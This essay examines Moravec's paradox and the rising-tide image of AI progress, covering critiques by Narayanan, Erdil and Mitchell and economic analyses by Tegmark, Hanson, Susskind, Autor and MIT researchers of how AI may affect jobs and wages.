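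The last row comes close to a literal test of Moravec's remark about one-year-olds. According to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, infants learn towards the end of their first year to find an object they have just seen someone hide. Guru and colleagues built a version for robots, in which two mugs drop onto a surface and one of them hides a ball. None of the five specialist programs lifted the right mug in more than 0.3% of trials. AMP1 succeeded every time at a similar task. The two studies used different set-ups, so the gap between their results is only suggestive, but both specialists in the Apple trials also failed the cup task completely.

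The tide hasn't reached most household work. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing. Cloth changes shape whenever anything touches it, and a sleeve may be hidden under another garment. Part of the difficulty is the robot's hand, which faster computers can help engineers design but can't replace. Newman notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and that nobody has made robot fingertips with thousands of sensors that can withstand heavy use.

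*Ripples and Puddles* also made a more specific forecast, which turned out to be wrong. Moravec expected machine intelligence to develop as it did in animals, starting with perception and movement and ending with humanlike reasoning. He doubted that it could develop in the opposite order, and thought reasoning programs would continue to lack broad verbal common sense. He was right about the hand-built reasoning programs of his day. But the models that are now best at controlling robot arms acquired much of their knowledge from text, and they use it to control the arms. Progress in general models is therefore improving performance on one of Moravec's peaks. In simulation, AMP1's success rate rose from 35.2% with Opus 4.5 to 82.8% with Opus 5.5.

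### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the whole attempt to rank tasks by height. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a representative sample of tasks. He says AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

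Selection of this kind can produce the paradox even when human and machine difficulty are unrelated. They are unrelated, for example, in a set of 100 tasks with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. If the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both are left out, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

This is a strong argument against the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is a weaker argument against the landscape, because under Tegmark's later definition, tasks that no person can do have a low elevation anyway. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines are a bigger problem for Moravec. He thought perception was hardest for machines, but a light meter can judge brightness.

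Narayanan divides tasks instead into closed domains with fixed rules and open-ended ones. Programs reason well in chess, where they can practise with exact, instant feedback, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Lean provides such feedback on mathematical proofs, so the results of 2026 fit his account. They also contradict his broader view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, at least for mathematics. Persuasion fits his account much less well, because it has no fixed rules and no exact test of a good argument, yet AI beat the experts at it.

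Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, where performance improved sharply around 2012. This shows that AI can quickly get better at a supposedly hard task. But he adds that most of the ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s and that it had to wait for graphics processors, which is very close to what Moravec would have said.

A common reply to Narayanan is that the paradox was never meant as a universal law. Moravec's 1988 sentence described the machines of the time, and it was true of them. The reply works, but if the paradox is only an observation about some striking cases, it gives no reason to expect that plumbing will resist automation longer than accountancy.

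### An attempt to make it predict

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) tried to supply such a reason. Erdil starts by correcting the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had written that a billion years of experience are encoded in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses and the genome only about 3 billion base pairs, so evolution cannot have written the skills in directly. (Moravec made much the same comparison in 1998.) Evolution could instead improve the brain's design and the way it learns.

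A task's evolutionary age alone is not enough to rank it by height, because basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions, while research, programming and managing a large company meet neither.

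He then suggests a way to estimate a task's height before a machine can do it. Strong natural selection for a skill leaves people nearly equal at it, so a large gap between the best people and the median person, after equal training, suggests that evolution has done little to improve the skill. Machines should match people at such tasks early. Erdil expected them to do so in the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art such as novels and music, and parts of senior management before they could match car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

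Two years later, both ends of that list look right, since AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and no robot can reliably do the laundry. This was fairly easy to predict, because by late 2024 language models were already advancing much faster than robots. The measure also has an obvious gap. People's results at predicting stock prices vary enormously, but that doesn't make the task easy for machines. Erdil calls the measure one signal among many and also gives a large role to the supply of training data. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) turns a similar idea into a score for American jobs, using four factors: variation in human performance, data, tacit knowledge and a gap in the efficiency of algorithms. If height depends on all four, any single ranking depends on how one weights them.

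### If the terrain is jagged

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks reordering the labels wouldn't solve the problem. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she writes that a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but that this doesn't hold for AI. Her example is a word problem about a boy picking kiwis. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were rather small, and models that could solve such problems did much worse. Those models are well behind today's, so the example is weak evidence about how current models do arithmetic. But other studies have found the same pattern in real work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar.

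Jaggedness is a bigger problem for Moravec's map than a wrong height. If Moravec had only put theorem proving too low, someone could redraw it higher. But if success at one task is weak evidence of success at similar tasks, then large regions such as "theorem proving" have no single height, and a user can't infer from one good answer that the next will be good.

The best-of-all-machines definition smooths this out only if different models fail in different places, and often they don't. The five robot programs that Guru and colleagues tested had quite different designs but failed in highly correlated ways, probably because their makers had fine-tuned them all on the same collection of robot data. The puzzle study likewise found that different companies' models tend to struggle with the same puzzles. If shared data are the cause, new data could remove many of these weak spots at once, and a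 task could go from unreliable to routine without any general rise in the water.

Moravec's landscape is still useful for estimating probabilities. More capable AI is more likely to succeed at most tasks, as the robot trials show, and human difficulty can help to rank tasks of the same narrow kind. Neither pattern is precise enough to establish that a particular task is beyond AI because AI still fails at a supposedly easier one. Establishing that requires testing AI on the task itself, under the conditions and at the speed that the work demands.

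## Jobs and wages at the waterline

In *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark told his audience to "avoid careers at the waterfront", which machines would soon take over. To identify safer jobs, *Career advice for the future*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, suggests asking whether a job requires social intelligence, whether it calls for creativity and clever solutions, and whether it takes place in an unpredictable environment. The more often the answer is yes, the safer the job. Tegmark's "relatively safe bets" include nurse, dentist, hairdresser, scientist, lawyer and programmer. He expected technology to eliminate many jobs for warehouse workers, cashiers, bakers and line cooks, and later for drivers.

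Of the careers Tegmark recommended as relatively safe, programmer has aged worst. AI coding agents are now good enough that the TasteVal study let one do all the programming in its experiments. Creativity also gives less protection than Tegmark expected, since a mathematician has used Claude to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His question about whether a job involves unpredictable environments has held up best, because robots still struggle in cluttered rooms.

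Tegmark's advice also works better for one person than for everyone. He warned that writers, actors and athletes would face little competition from machines for a while but brutal competition from other people around the world. If millions of people left automated jobs for nursing and hairdressing, they would face similar competition there, and those jobs could pay badly even if machines still couldn't do them.

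### Better, cheaper or preferred

Tegmark is right that, by his definition of AGI, anyone who expects that humans will always do some jobs better than machines is ruling AGI out. But AGI wouldn't necessarily leave everyone without a job, because employers and customers care about more than who does a task best.

They care about cost, for a start. If a person does h units of work an hour for a wage w, and a machine does m units an hour at a cost of c, the person is cheaper when

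w / h < c / m, or w < c × h / m.

Suppose a machine cleans offices twice as fast as a person. If the machine rents for $60 an hour, a cleaner who charges less than $30 an hour can keep the job. The rent might stay high even if machines were better at everything, because a machine that is cleaning can't be doing something more valuable, such as research. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is a good reason to expect some work for people after AGI, but it doesn't guarantee them a living. If machines became so plentiful that the rent fell to $1 an hour, the cleaner would have to charge less than 50 cents.

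Customers may also prefer that a person do the work. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind described restaurant diners who felt short-changed when they learned that their coffee came from a capsule machine. In blind tests, people struggle to tell such coffee from a barista's. Better machines can't take over a job like this, because customers are paying partly for a human to do it.

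Susskind thinks people overestimate how many jobs depend on a personal touch. Accountants often tell him their clients want one, and he answers that the clients want their taxes done well and would accept a cheaper way. Sometimes people even prefer the machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA as a parody of a psychoanalyst, let his secretary try it, and after a few questions she asked him to leave the room.

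Tegmark accepts that people might choose to keep some human jobs for the income and sense of purpose. His argument therefore rebuts only the claim that humans will always be better than machines at something. Someone who expects AGI can still expect some paid human work.

### Hanson's shore

How well the remaining work would pay depends on what machines do to the rest of the economy. Hanson addressed this in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, which pictures a cross-section of land and sea. The tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, are on the high ground. The tasks that machines do are in the ocean, and those that both do equally well are on the shore. The water rises when machines get smarter or cheaper, so Hanson's shore depends on cost, which Tegmark's definition of height leaves out.

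When the water rises, machines replace people at the newly flooded tasks, which pushes wages down. But most tasks are complements, meaning that doing one better makes the others more valuable, so the tasks still above water become worth more. Hanson's example is the car industry of the 1920s. Machines did most of the assembly, and because they turned out so many cars, a good design was worth far more. Designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Hanson thought the gains had mostly outweighed the losses so far, but saw no reason why they always would.

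A simple illustration, which is not Hanson's own, shows how much the gains have to cover. Suppose that every task earns an equal slice of the economy's income and that people receive the slices for the tasks they do. Then

wage = human share of tasks × output per worker.

If the human share falls from 50% to 40%, output per worker must rise by 25% to keep wages level. If the share falls to 5%, output must rise tenfold. At growth of 2% a year, a 25% rise takes about 11 years and a tenfold rise about 116. Growth can therefore keep wages level if the tide rises slowly, but a fast rise would lower them for a very long time unless growth also sped up.

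The assumption of equal slices is probably too gloomy. When machines make something very cheap, people may spend less of their income on it and more on things that still need human work. Hanson noted that about two-thirds of income in rich countries still went directly to wages, even after machines had taken over most farm work and much factory work.

Hanson's most distinctive idea is the wide plateau. If many human tasks lie at nearly the same height, the water can rise for years just below them with little effect, and then a small further rise floods them all. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were whole-brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so they would become competitive at most of them at about the same time.

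Hanson expected the economy to grow much faster after that. Factories can make machine workers far more quickly than people can raise and educate children, which might by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing also falls faster than the economy grows, and a larger computer industry would push it down faster still. Hanson compared this with the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and suggested that the world economy might go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every week to a month. At that pace, the tenfold rise in the illustration would take less than four months. But two past jumps are very weak evidence for that estimate.

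Faster growth protects wages only if there are some jobs that machines cannot fill. Hanson thought that rich people might still pay to have real humans serve and entertain them, and wages for those jobs could rise. If machines could fill every job, most people could not live on their wages. Owners of land and of businesses that make or supply machines would become enormously rich, and he thought a small part of that wealth would be enough for everyone to live comfortably. This resembles Moravec's comfortable retirement, and it depends just as much on people owning or receiving a share of the wealth.

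### New land

Hanson's cross-section, like Moravec's terrain, has a fixed set of tasks, but real economies keep adding new ones. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured this by comparing editions of the index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. New titles included airplane designer in 1950, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010. The paper estimates that about 60% of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles that the index had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

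The estimate is rough because the Bureau doesn't count the workers under each title. Autor and colleagues assumed, for example, that if half of an occupation's titles were new, half of its workers held them. Most new titles reflect new expertise in an existing activity, such as the electrical work for solar panels, or the growth of a niche such as nail care. Entirely new work, such as aviation, is rarer. The Wright brothers each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910.

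New work also doesn't always appear where people have lost the old. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid services. Autor and colleagues compared patents with descriptions of occupations and found that inventions that improved what an occupation produces led to new job titles and more jobs, while those that did workers' tasks reduced employment and created no new titles. The losses from automation seem to have grown in the past four decades while the gains from the other inventions have not, though the measures are too imprecise to confirm this.

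Sixty percent in 78 years averages about 0.8% of employment a year. New work appearing at that rate can offset gradual automation. If machines took over a large part of existing work within a decade, new work would have to appear several times faster than it did in the twentieth century.

New work would also have to suit people better than machines. Susskind (2021) points out in *Technological Unemployment* that many economic models assume this. HRM, an Australian human resources magazine, quotes him as saying it is "wrong to think that necessarily human beings will be best placed" to do the new tasks. His example is satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better today but will later make driverless cars more efficient.

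Susskind calls the gradual spread of machines into human work "task encroachment." He distrusts claims that it has a permanent limit, because economists have made such claims before and been wrong. Under an influential theory from 2003, machines could do only routine tasks, whose rules a person can spell out. That seemed to rule out driving a car or diagnosing an illness, until programs learned to do such things from examples instead of explicit rules. In the lecture summary *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) argues that demand for human work could, but need not, wither as machines replace people at more tasks and complement them at fewer.

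The history of new work is less reassuring than it looks because past machines were specialised. A power loom could not do the new job of repairing looms, but a general AI model can at least attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it in words. New tasks that consist of reading and writing may therefore be under water almost from the start, while those that need hands, or that customers want a person to do, are more likely to stay dry.

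### Water that rises everywhere at once

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured how well AI does ordinary text-based work. The MIT researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which left about 63% of the list. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 of these tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. GPT-5 wrote six realistic cases for each task, and the researchers used one or two. Five of the models answered each case in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers without being told that they came from AI.

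In more than 60,000 evaluations, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without edits. The share was lowest for legal tasks, at 50%, and highest for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%. About half of all the answers were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share of usable answers overstates the labour a firm would save, because somebody has to read every answer to find the 40% that aren't good enough.

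The researchers then asked how much success depends on task duration, the time the task takes a person. They fitted the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(T),

where p is the chance of success and T is the task duration. The slope, b, shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27. For the research and software tasks that METR uses to evaluate AI, they report −1.08. Starting from a task that AI completes 60% of the time, the two slopes give these success rates:

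| Task duration | Mertens and colleagues (−0.27) | METR's data (−1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth as long | 72% | 93% |
| One tenth as long | 66% | 82% |
| The same | 60% | 60% |
| Ten times as long | 53% | 34% |
| A hundred times as long | 47% | 15% |

With the steep slope, AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones. As models improve, the boundary moves toward longer tasks, and workers see AI go from useless to reliable at their task within a short time. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. With the shallow slope, AI is fairly good at tasks of every length and gets better at all of them together, which they call a rising tide. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares the rising tide to standing on a beach and seeing "the water rising around everyone, step by step".

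The MIT researchers' rising tide is almost the opposite of Moravec's. In his landscape, the water covers the low ground completely and leaves the high ground dry, so a sharp shoreline moves uphill. This is closer to what the researchers call a crashing wave. In their rising tide, there is hardly a shoreline because nearly every task is partly under water.

The gap between the slopes is large, and nobody has fully explained it. Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data changed the slope only to −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of task duration could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, such as finding a subtle bug, whereas most office work is more open-ended. Subject matter alone can't explain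 the gap, because computer and mathematical tasks in their study had a slope of only −0.29.

The task design may also matter, because each case fitted into about 150 words and included all the information needed to solve it. A job that takes a person five days usually involves finding that information, working with files and other people, and correcting early mistakes. It may lose much of what makes it hard when it is reduced to one question and a short answer. Mertens and colleagues argue that the 700-word limit on answers should have hurt long tasks most, which would make the true curve even flatter. But short answers also give graders less text in which to find mistakes. The shallow slope is therefore good evidence about self-contained writing and analysis, but weaker evidence about whole projects.

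METR's data also have problems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so they show little about longer work. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the best models now succeed at so many of the tasks that the results depend increasingly on the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered by up to 20% the estimated task duration at which recent models succeed half the time.

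Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025, leading models will produce usable answers to most of these text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. That label now looks doubtful because the newest models in their study date from August 2025, before the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, so progress may already have been faster than they assumed.

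Mertens sees the gradual rise as good news because it gives people time to adapt, but how much time depends on how employers respond. Many firms will not hand over a task until AI is reliable enough, and a shallow slope means that very different tasks reach any given standard within a short time of each other. In the study, the task duration that leading models could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. At that rate, going from six-minute tasks to five-day tasks takes about nine or ten doublings, or roughly two years. Text-based work may therefore resemble Hanson's plateau, even though today's AI is nothing like a brain emulation, and jobs could change much more abruptly than success rates.

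Adoption could also lag far behind. In a real office the necessary information may be scattered or confidential, regulations may require a person, and setting up the system may cost a small firm more than it saves. Most jobs also include physical or personal tasks that the study left out. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change rather than disappear as AI takes over some of their tasks.

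The shallow slope weakens Tegmark's career advice, because moving from short text-based tasks to longer ones might gain a worker only about two years. In *How not to lose your job to AI*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends learning to use AI to solve real problems, which is closer to working at the waterfront. On Hanson's model, that makes sense as long as machines can't yet do the tasks next to the ones they have taken over, because those neighbouring tasks gain value. The organisation also expects jobs that need a physical presence, such as construction and surgery, to be relatively unaffected until robotics catches up.
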